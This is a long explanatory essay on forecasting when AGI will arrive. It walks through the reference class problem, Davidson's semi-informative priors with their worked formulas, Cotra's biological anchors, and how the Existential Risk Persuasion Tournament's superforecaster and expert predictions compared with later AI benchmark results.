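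Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English tuberculosis patients in Madeira. The advice is sensible but doesn't help if nobody has counted those patients, and the two wider figures can't be combined to work out the figure for this narrower class.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem also arises for someone who thinks of probabilities as degrees of belief. She still has to decide which facts about Smith to base her belief on, and different facts support different beliefs. Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional, so that Smith has one chance of recovery given that he is English and another given that he is ill. This removes the question of which is his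 real chance, but his doctor still has to choose one to act on.

For AGI, the narrowest reference class is past attempts to build it, all of which had failed when Davidson wrote. Wider classes include successes, but their success rates differ, and nobody has statistics for the cases that fall into more than one class.

### Does being the first of its kind matter?

AGI's uniqueness does not rule out using a base rate, because every event is unique if you describe it in enough detail. Only one team wrote Kahneman's textbook, but the record of other teams was still a far better guide than that team's own plan.

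This reply proves less than it seems to, because every event also has descriptions that fit many others. AGI is a research goal, an invention and a thing with a three-word name, but the record of things with three-word names would not help anyone forecast it. The difficulty is finding a class whose members resemble AGI in whatever drives the outcome.

The curriculum expert could remember teams that had finished, but AGI has no past successes to count. Dividing zero successes by the number of years people have tried gives a probability of zero for next year. The same calculation made in 1902 would have ruled out powered flight in 1903. So the forecaster needs a rule that allows for things that have not happened yet, and evidence from other cases about how hard such things are to achieve.

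### What people mean by "outside view"

In a 2021 post, Kokotajlo complained that people use "outside view" for counting similar cases, but also for extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for their own biases, deferring to experts, and distrusting a conclusion because it sounds strange. Some of these may be good habits, but the evidence from Tetlock's tournaments is about reference classes, and it doesn't support the other methods just because they share the name. Kokotajlo suggested dropping the term and saying which method you mean.

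His advice would help with biological anchors. Humbali defends them by appealing to the outside view, whereas Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) classifies Cotra's model as an inside view, because it assumes that training compute is the main obstacle to transformative AI. Davidson calls his own approach an outside view but admits that this stretches the term slightly. His inputs include both counts of past cases and general facts, such as the growing number of researchers.

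### Laplace's rule

Davidson started from a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a similar problem. Suppose all you know about the world is that the sun has risen on each of the N days so far. Laplace assumed that sunrise has some fixed but unknown chance each day, and that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another one tomorrow is

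(N + 1) / (N + 2)

You get the same answer by adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the ordinary frequency. The probability gets close to certainty but never reaches it.

To apply the rule to AGI, treat each year of research as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and no successes, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years up to 2036 was

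65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

which leaves about 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is too high. The same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and people could have known this before seeing any attempts at AI fail.

The early figures also depend on how long a trial lasts. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Trial length matters less over time, and monthly trials still give about 20% for 2021 to 2036. The estimates remain too optimistic, though, because under Laplace's rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived so far. Anyone who thinks AGI already looked difficult in 1956 has a further reason for doubt, and should put the chance for 2021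 to 2036 below 20%.

### Davidson's formula

Davidson's version has two inputs that the forecaster can set. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

v / (v/p + n)

The first-trial probability, p, is the chance of success in the first year of trying, as a forecaster would judge it before seeing any results. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how firmly the forecaster holds to that judgement as failures come in. The imaginary record contains v successes in v/p trials. Laplace's rule sets p to 1/2 and v to 1, which gives one success in two trials. Davidson prefers one success in 300 trials.

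When v is 1, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

For the 16 years after 2020, Laplace's p gives 16/(2 + 64 + 15) = 16/81, the same 20% as before. A p of 1/300 gives 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

The formula also makes p easier to interpret, because when v is 1, the chance of success within the first 1/p − 1 years is exactly one half. Someone who chooses p = 1/300 is therefore assuming that, in 1956, AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

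A person who expected such a long wait learns little from 64 years of failure, which lower her annual probability only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the failures so far are a poor argument against AGI arriving soon. Under this formula, only someone who expected in 1956 that AGI would take around 1,500 years or more would now put the probability of AGI by 2036 below 1%. The failures matter more to people who expected AGI early, because they limit that probability to at most 20%, however high p is.

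The effect of v is easiest to see with a larger p. If p is 1/100 and a century passes without success, the annual chance falls to 1/1,100 when v is 0.1, to 1/200 when v is 1, and to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson finds the drop far too large when v is 0.1, since a century of failure is only mildly surprising if the annual chance is 1/100. He finds it too small when v is 10, and favours values from 0.5 to 1.

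Hájek, who reviewed Davidson's report with Jeremy Strasser, helped to connect v with the choice of reference class. If AGI clearly belongs to one class and its members were all about equally difficult, the forecaster can be confident in p and should use a large v. If AGI might belong to several classes that disagree, she should use a small v. But v has little effect on the forecast. With p at 1/300, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%, while raising p to 1/100 more than doubles it.

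### Four classes for setting p

Davidson estimated p from four reference classes. He chose them because he could get a number from each, and he doesn't claim they are the most relevant. The last column of the table shows the result of the formula above with v set to 1.

| Reference class | Value of p | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000 | above 0.5% |
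| The same, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | below 8.9%, or below 4.2% |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considers the ambitious technologies the most informative class. He lists 11 advances from fields such as medicine, transport and energy, with a median completion time of 75 years. All 11 succeeded, so the list doesn't show how often such projects fail. If the median were still 75 years with failures included, p would be 1/76 and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 10%. Davidson's cautious estimate of 1/300 assumes only a 25% chance of success in the first century. He chose this lower figure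 by judgement, to allow for failed projects he didn't count and for the possibility that AGI is unusually hard.

Davidson checks the method against the class of technologies under development in 2020. He assumes that scientists were working on ten potentially transformative technologies and that fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, will arrive in any ten-year period. If p were much higher than 1/100 for all ten, the formula would predict more breakthroughs than that. His figures are consistent if each effort has already failed for about a century, which lowers the annual probability of success from 1/100 to 1/200. He puts little trust in the exact figures.

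He assumes that the class of past transformative technologies has two members. AGI can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than a transformative technology of any kind, so this class gives an upper limit on AGI's probability for that year. He concedes that perhaps no past technology has had as large an impact as AGI would, in which case the class is empty.

The figure for mathematical conjectures comes from AI Impacts, which looked at how long notable open problems had taken to solve. About one in 170 was solved per year of research. These are the best data for any of the four classes, but Davidson thinks they are the least informative, because proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI. The class that most resembles AGI has no count of failures.

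Davidson combined the classes informally and settled on a range for p from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single guess. That range gives between 1.5% and 9% for 2036. He thinks someone could reasonably disagree with the numbers he drew from each class by a factor of three or more. (Epoch AI reports his best guess for p as 4%, which is actually the resulting probability for 2036. A p of 4% would have meant an even chance of AGI by 1980.)

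Davidson's four classes give fairly similar values of p, which is somewhat reassuring. But his reviewers suggested several others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold, and the delay between the first idea of a technology and its realisation. That delay was about a century for computers, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and more than two thousand years for flight, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson didn't work out what p these would give, but the flight example alone suggests that his four classes agree partly because of which ones he chose. He also chose them in 2021, knowing that AGI had not arrived, although p should reflect what someone could have judged in 1956.

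Davidson has a separate argument against a high p. If a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and sets p at 1/10, she should be very surprised that AGI had not arrived by 2020, and her probability that it is impossible rises to 67%. Her forecast for 2036 is then only 5.9%, lower than the 7.9% she would get from a p of 1/50. Davidson finds such a large swing towards impossibility implausible, and takes it as a strong reason to keep p below 1/20.

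The same considerations help with the worry that this approach would give a respectable probability to finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be different. No serious field is looking for the stone, people searched for it for centuries without success, and there is much more reason to think it impossible. With AGI, human beings are proof that general intelligence can exist. This is a fair answer, but it means that the result depends mostly on judgments about the inputs, which are made before anyone uses the formula.

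### Counting researchers instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. Using a percentage allows for diminishing returns, since an extra thousand researcher-years matters much more to a young field than to a large one.

To set p for these smaller trials, he assumed that a field growing at an ordinary rate should get the same forecast as before. He took the ordinary rate to be 4.3% a year, the growth rate of the effective number of researchers in the United States between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used 11%, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers over the previous 20 years.

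At that rate each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. Putting these into the formula gives

40 / (300 + 159 + 39) ≈ 8%

The number of future trials has gone up two and a half times, but the forecast only roughly doubles because there are also more failures to count. The forecast also depends on what growth rate one considers ordinary. If that rate is 8.6%, which is at the high end for individual fields, the forecast is only 5.1%.

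### Counting computation

In Davidson's third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He starts the count at the amount of computation one dollar would buy in 1956. He assumes that by 2036 computation will be 100 times cheaper and the largest training run will cost either $100 million or $100 billion. Under these assumptions, the largest run in 2036 would use 3.3 or 6.3 orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-3.

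Davidson then needed a value of p for each 1% increase. One way to set it is to estimate how many doublings of computation have the same effect as one doubling of research effort. He estimates about five, based on the study of image classifiers that misled Cotra. That study found a 44-fold reduction in computation, or about 5.5 doublings, over seven years in which the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. With p at 1/300 per calendar year, this gives 7% for 2036 at the lower spending level and 13% at the higher one.

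If algorithms improved threefold a year, as Alexander now assumes, the saving over seven years would be about 11 doublings instead of 5.5. This correction brings Cotra's date forward, but in the version of Davidson's model with an exchange rate of ten, it would lower the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.1% to 4.4%. Davidson uses the study only to divide the credit for progress between research and computation. If research deserves more of the credit, the rapid growth in computation counts for less, and the hermit can't take into account that progress as a whole has been faster than expected.

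### The brain comes back in

Davidson's other way of setting p for computation uses biological anchors. He says this departs somewhat from the spirit of his report and that he doesn't literally believe any of the biological hypotheses. He included them because they gave broadly similar results.

He uses the same figures as Cotra for a brain's upbringing (10²⁴ FLOP) and for evolution (10⁴¹). He adds the cost of running a brain for two weeks, about 10²¹ FLOP, on the reasoning that developers would have to run an AGI for at least that long to find its faults. From these he builds three forecasts:

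- In the lifetime version, counting starts in 1956, and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time someone uses 10²⁴ FLOP.
- In the evolution version, counting starts at 10²¹ FLOP, and the 50% point is 10⁴¹.
- In the log-uniform version, AGI is equally likely to need any order of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, with 20% left over for higher amounts.

| Basis for the forecast | AGI by 2036, largest run costs $100 million | AGI by 2036, largest run costs $100 billion |
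|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate between research and computation | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |

It looks odd that evolution gives a higher probability than a lifetime, when it puts the 50% point 17 orders of magnitude further away. The explanation is in the failures. With v at 1 and very small trials, the chance of success over the next b orders of magnitude is

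b / (M + a + b)

where M is the distance from the starting point to the 50% point and a is the distance already covered, both in orders of magnitude. For evolution, M is 20. GPT-3 had covered only about 2.5 of them, so the next 3.3 give 3.3/25.8, or 13%. For a lifetime, M is about 18, because the count starts from the tiny amount of computation that a dollar bought in 1956. GPT-3 had covered nearly all of that distance without becoming AGI, and the same 3.3 orders of magnitude give only 8 or 9%.

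The brain's computing power affects this result mainly by changing when the count of failures starts. If AGI was impossible until computers roughly matched the brain's power, the decades of failure before then are almost no evidence about when it will arrive. Davidson uses the same idea when he considers counting calendar years or researchers from 2000, about when 10¹⁵ FLOP/s first cost $1 billion.

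### Davidson's final range

The four computation forecasts average 15% across both spending levels, compared with 8% for researchers and 4% for calendar years. Davidson combined the three kinds of trial by giving each an initial weight. He then reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI by 2020 look likely, because AGI had not arrived by then. He did this for a deliberately low set of inputs, a central set and a high set. The last row below gives the total weight on versions that use a figure for the brain or for evolution.

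| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| p per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Weight that depends on biology | 0% | 25% | 80% |

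The biological anchors have only a moderate effect on the central estimate. If their 25% weight went to the exchange-rate version instead, the probability for 2036 would fall from 7.5%, Davidson's figure before rounding, to about 6%. The high estimate depends on them much more, mostly because its calendar-year and researcher versions start in 2000. A forecaster who treats Davidson's result as an independent check on Cotra's would count some of the same evidence twice.

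The two forecasts are still far apart. Epoch AI reads Davidson's central distribution as giving about an 11% chance of AGI by 2050, while Cotra's model gave a 47% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by then. Davidson meant his number as a prior, a starting probability that a forecaster should adjust after looking at actual AI systems. In 2021 he thought that evidence from those systems could rule out AGI for the next few years, and he calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6%.

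That date has passed without AGI, but some of his other inputs are also out of date. His central case had the largest training run costing $1 billion in 2036 and using about 4.3 orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-3. Grok 4 had covered 3.2 of those orders of magnitude by July 2025. Anyone using the model now would have to expect many more trials before 2036 than he did, and also count the recent failures. In the evolution version, those extra failures only lower the chance that the next tenfold increase in computation produces AGI from about 4.3% to 3.7%.

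### What was the first trial?

One can object that "the first trial" has no clear meaning, because research is continuous and later work builds on earlier work. A field in its first year also has no real chance of reaching a goal that takes many steps, so AI research in 1957 could not have produced AGI. If p is the probability of that outcome, it is hard to see how a reference class could help us estimate it.

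Part of this objection is about dividing continuous research into separate trials. Davidson answers that the size of the trials doesn't matter as long as p is adjusted to match. If a forecaster sets p so that AGI has a 10% chance in the first 20 years, she gets practically the same forecast whether each trial lasts a year or a month. His own calculations use increases of 0.01% instead of 1%, and even smaller increases don't change the results.

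The starting date is more awkward, but it doesn't matter much if p is low. With p at 1/300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would reduce it to 0.2% if every year counted equally. Davidson thinks equal weighting is unreasonable because technology advanced so slowly in ancient times. When he weights each year by its technological progress, the years before 1956 amount to about 139 modern years, and the forecast is 3.1%.

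To model the steps, he built a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own p. The chance of completing them all in a given year starts near zero, rises for some decades, then slowly declines. He kept the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%. The probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% with a single achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100, because probability shifts from the early years to later ones.

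Davidson's most general answer is that nobody has to believe in trials. The formula describes a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will take, and one can judge that distribution directly. On this reading, p is a way of stating the median, and a p of 1/300 means a median of 299 years of research. This seems to me the right reading, since a reference class can contain evidence about how long projects take but hardly any about the chance of success in a single trial in 1957. It also makes the weakness of the evidence clearer, because his best reference class has a median of 75 years and includes only successes.

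As Davidson points out, the version with several achievements is limited because it assumes only that at least one of them was still missing in 2020. If three were missing, and each independently had the 20% chance of arriving by 2036 that Laplace's rule gives, the chance of getting all three by then would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. Finding out how many are missing requires evidence about AI systems that the hermit doesn't have.

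## What superforecasters predicted about AI, and how it turned out

Davidson asked what someone who knew nothing about AI systems should believe about when AGI will arrive. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to people who were free to look up information, many of whom had a proven record in forecasting. Some of their answers can be used as inputs to Cotra's model, and others can now be checked against what happened.

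### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament's 59 questions. They first forecast alone, then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts. Later, superforecasters and experts also exchanged arguments with each other. The tournament had four stages in all, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

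Prizes for accuracy work for questions about 2024 or 2030, but forecasters can't wait until 2100 to be paid. For long-run questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that past experiments support the technique. But if a whole group shares a mistake, forecasters score best by predicting that mistake. The institute also rewarded persuasive written arguments.

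Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result is likely to prove them wrong soon.

The experts' forecasts on AI should be treated with some caution. Only nine AI specialists forecast when advanced AI would arrive, and only five gave a probability of AGI by a stated year, so the figures for "experts" often include people who study nuclear weapons or disease. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may not have been typical of the group. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and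 was more worried about AI than most, didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with.

### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

Three of the questions covered the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of image classifiers. About 30 superforecasters answered each. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converted their median answers into inputs for Cotra's model.

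| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 (her 2022 revision) | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

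The forecasts in the two columns cover slightly different things. The superforecasters predicted retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for large companies paying half to a third as much. The superforecasters' forecast of algorithmic progress covered only one image benchmark and only the years up to 2030. The 2.5-year figure for spending is an average that allows for slower growth after 2040.

Hadshar calculated the superforecasters' doubling times from their forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so those forecasts can be recovered from the doubling times. If the cost of the largest run starts at $35 million in 2024 and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches only about $300 million in 2050. Over the same 26 years, the price of computation falls about 80-fold. The largest run of 2050 would therefore use roughly 690 times as much computation as the largest run of 2024. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the rate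 in Epoch AI's data, that increase takes about five years.

Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation transformative AI would need, because the tournament had no questions on that. The table gives the model's probability that developers can afford that much computation.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
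| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters' most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters' most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The superforecasters' numbers make the median about 40 years later. (Hadshar's companion post on timelines gives about 2080, but 2090 fits the model's output better, since a straight line between its 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100 reaches 50% in 2088.) For the aggressive row, Hadshar combined high forecasts for spending and algorithms with a low one for prices, and for the conservative row did the reverse. Errors in all three forecasts are unlikely to shift the date in the same direction unless they share a cause, so these rows probably span a very wide range. Even so, the aggressive inputs give later dates than Cotra's.

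Spending made the most difference, followed by the price of computation. Superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but this had little effect, probably because her model limits the total gain from them. After that limit, available computation grows only through lower prices and higher spending. With the superforecasters' values, it grows about 1.3-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes nine years, compared with about four under Cotra's values before spending reaches its own ceiling.

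None of this shows what superforecasters thought of biological anchors. Hadshar doubts that they would have accepted the model's assumptions, and adds that the same inputs are compatible with very early dates if AGI needs much less computation than Cotra supposed. The exercise tests Cotra's trends in how much computation is affordable, but not her use of biology to estimate how much AGI needs.

### What was already wrong by 2023

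The superforecasters' prediction for the cost of the largest training run failed first. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $63 million to train, according to a leak cited by Astral Codex Ten. That was nearly twice what the median superforecaster expected the largest run to cost by the end of 2024. The superforecasters also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. By Epoch AI's estimate, the 2023 figure was already higher than they expected for 2024 and outside their 90% range. Cotra's figure was also wrong, but closer. Hadshar finds it striking that the superforecasters' numbers failed so soon, given that they made them after Cotra had made hers and for an earlier date.

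The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra did. They expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, and Cotra expected it to fall more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in December 2022 that it had been halving every nine months, which is faster than either forecast.

Cotra's spending forecast looked too high in 2023, and after technology shares fell in 2022 she had become less confident that a billion-dollar training run would happen by 2025. A fairer comparison multiplies dollars by computation per dollar, since the model uses that product. Cotra's figures for 2025 give a largest run of 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The superforecasters' figures for 2024 give 2.5 × 10²⁵, though nobody in the tournament forecast the product itself. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, which makes Cotra's product nearly eight times too high and the superforecasters'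 20 times too low, although about a factor of two of the latter comes from Grok 4 appearing half a year after their date. A larger run may have gone unreported, but on these figures both starting points were off by about an order of magnitude.

Part of the superforecasters' error over prices came from an outdated Wikipedia article on the cost of computing. The question's description pointed to the article, and many forecasters took their baseline from it without noticing the problem. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. As a result, they predicted prices for 2024 that were higher than those already available.

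### What the superforecasters themselves expected

After the tournament 78 superforecasters answered a survey about AGI and transformative AI. It ran from November 2022 to February 2023, with no prizes and no discussion, and ChatGPT came out while it was under way. The medians were well below the model's 35% for 2070:

| Survey question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
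| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.75% | 16% | 15% |
| World output growing more than 15% in some year by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that changes the world about as much. It counted transformative AI as having arrived if world output in a year exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%. That threshold is high, but lower than the 30% annual growth that Cotra pictured.

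The 3.75% and 35% figures can be consistent, since the model's figure covers only whether someone can afford the computation. A superforecaster who accepted both would have to believe that, if the computation became affordable by 2070, there would be only about a one-in-nine chance of 15% growth by then. Someone who doubted Cotra's method, or thought that economies absorb inventions slowly, could believe that. The corresponding chance for AGI is a little over one in three.

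Other answers are inconsistent. The last two rows of the table both give the probability of a year of growth above 15%, one by 2070 and the other by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, yet all three groups gave a lower median probability for 2100. A median can't fall like this when the same people answer both questions consistently, so at least some respondents contradicted themselves. On another pair of questions, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, while 38% agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072.

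The answers also depended heavily on how the institute put the question. In the tournament itself, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", and experts gave 2046. To qualify, a single system had to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to expose it as a machine;
- answer questions well across many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews;
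- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

Superforecasters also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, giving 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. A straight line between the last two figures gives about 42% for 2070, more than three times the survey's 13%. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since Bostrom might recognise an AGI that was too expensive to replace workers. Part may come from the sample, because only about 30 superforecasters answered the question about Bostrom.

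Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. This is an example of what Kahneman and Tversky called anchoring. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities and may well be less susceptible, but a figure like 3.75% shouldn't be relied on to the nearest percentage point.

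### How the near-term questions resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. (The institute counts 172 in total, presumably because many of the 59 asked about several dates.) The institute published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Four of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems achieved.

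| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Everyone underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than the rest. The same thing had happened in an earlier contest, for which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated the scores the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers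 improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating.

Both groups overestimated progress on climate technologies, whereas they had underestimated it on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. As with AI, superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which this time made their forecasts more accurate.

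Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individuals and perhaps slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

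### The 2026 panel

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project to track the forecasts of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports that the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

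Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80%, so a panellist who held both median expert views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050. The definition is also strict, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The answer depends on whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists. Such questions are easy to misreport, and the institute has already had to correct its account of an earlier one.

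In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive 14 years later than experts did, but in 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than experts did. The people and definitions have changed, so this doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved, but the gap between the groups has at least closed on this question.

The June survey also asked for forecasts of near-term progress on METR's time horizon, which can be checked much sooner than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The old error seems to persist. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

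### Base rates, the choice of series, or the adjustment?

The success of the simple rules suggests that these misses don't discredit the habit of starting from past cases. Extending a trend is a direct use of the past, and individuals would have scored better overall by doing it. The mistakes over chip prices don't count against the habit either, because those forecasters checked the record, as Tetlock advises, but relied on outdated data.

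The choice of series did more harm, as the cost of training runs shows. One team observed that the largest runs had cost about $10 million for several years. Another pointed out that a trend published by OpenAI in 2018 implied a cost of at least $200 million for the largest run of 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. Both teams had some reason to think growth had stalled, but a later analysis with more data found that the cost was still doubling about every six months. A careful person could have defended either a flat series or six-month doubling, but starting from $10 million in mid-2022, the first gives $10 million at the end of 2024 and the second gives $320 million.

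For AI as a whole, many superforecasters seem to have used a different reference class. McCluskey recalls that they suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He found this understandable, because anyone who followed AI through news headlines would have noticed 75 years of exaggeration. Sceptics also cited technologies such as the internet, which raised economic growth less than people had predicted. These are fair reference classes for enthusiasts' claims, and they may be relevant to the question about 15% growth. They are much less relevant to predicting a language model's score on a mathematics test two years later, for which forecasters had the scores of earlier models.

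The adjustment also went wrong, partly because of its starting point. Hadshar reports that forecasters who predicted low spending applied a modest multiplier to present costs, while those who predicted high spending asked what companies could afford and how fast they might get there. The median forecast of $35 million is three and a half times the $10 million that one team started from, but a quantity that doubles every six months grows that much in less than a year. Tetlock's advice to adjust cautiously suits a quantity that stays roughly constant. When growth is exponential, a forecaster who adjusts cautiously from the current level is in effect predicting that growth will nearly stop. Adjusting cautiously from the growth rate instead gives a much higher forecast.

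The forecasters' slowness to revise their predictions is harder to excuse. Hypermind's forecasters had seen a year of results when they underestimated AI progress again. The institute went back to a few of the tournament's participants in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly kept their forecasts.

Bolder forecasts about technology in general would have made the superforecasters more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. They needed to know which technology was the exception. People who followed AI closely were better at recognizing this, but still not very good at it.

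### Do near-term misses matter for the long run?

Superforecasters can reply that none of this bears much on when AGI will arrive, because an AI system can win a medal at mathematics and still be unable to do most people's jobs. The institute's own analysis gives them some support. It found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of long-term risk. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most convinced of the danger from AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, so short-run results provide little evidence about whether those people are right.

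This defence applies equally to the experts, whose better record on AI benchmarks would not make their date of 2046 any more credible. It also removes the usual reason for listening to superforecasters, which is their accuracy on short-term questions.

The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they look, because all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. Counting them as a single surprise favours it by only about 2.5 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower end. It applies to beliefs about the pace of AI in the early 2020s, and a forecaster's date for AGI depends on much more than that.

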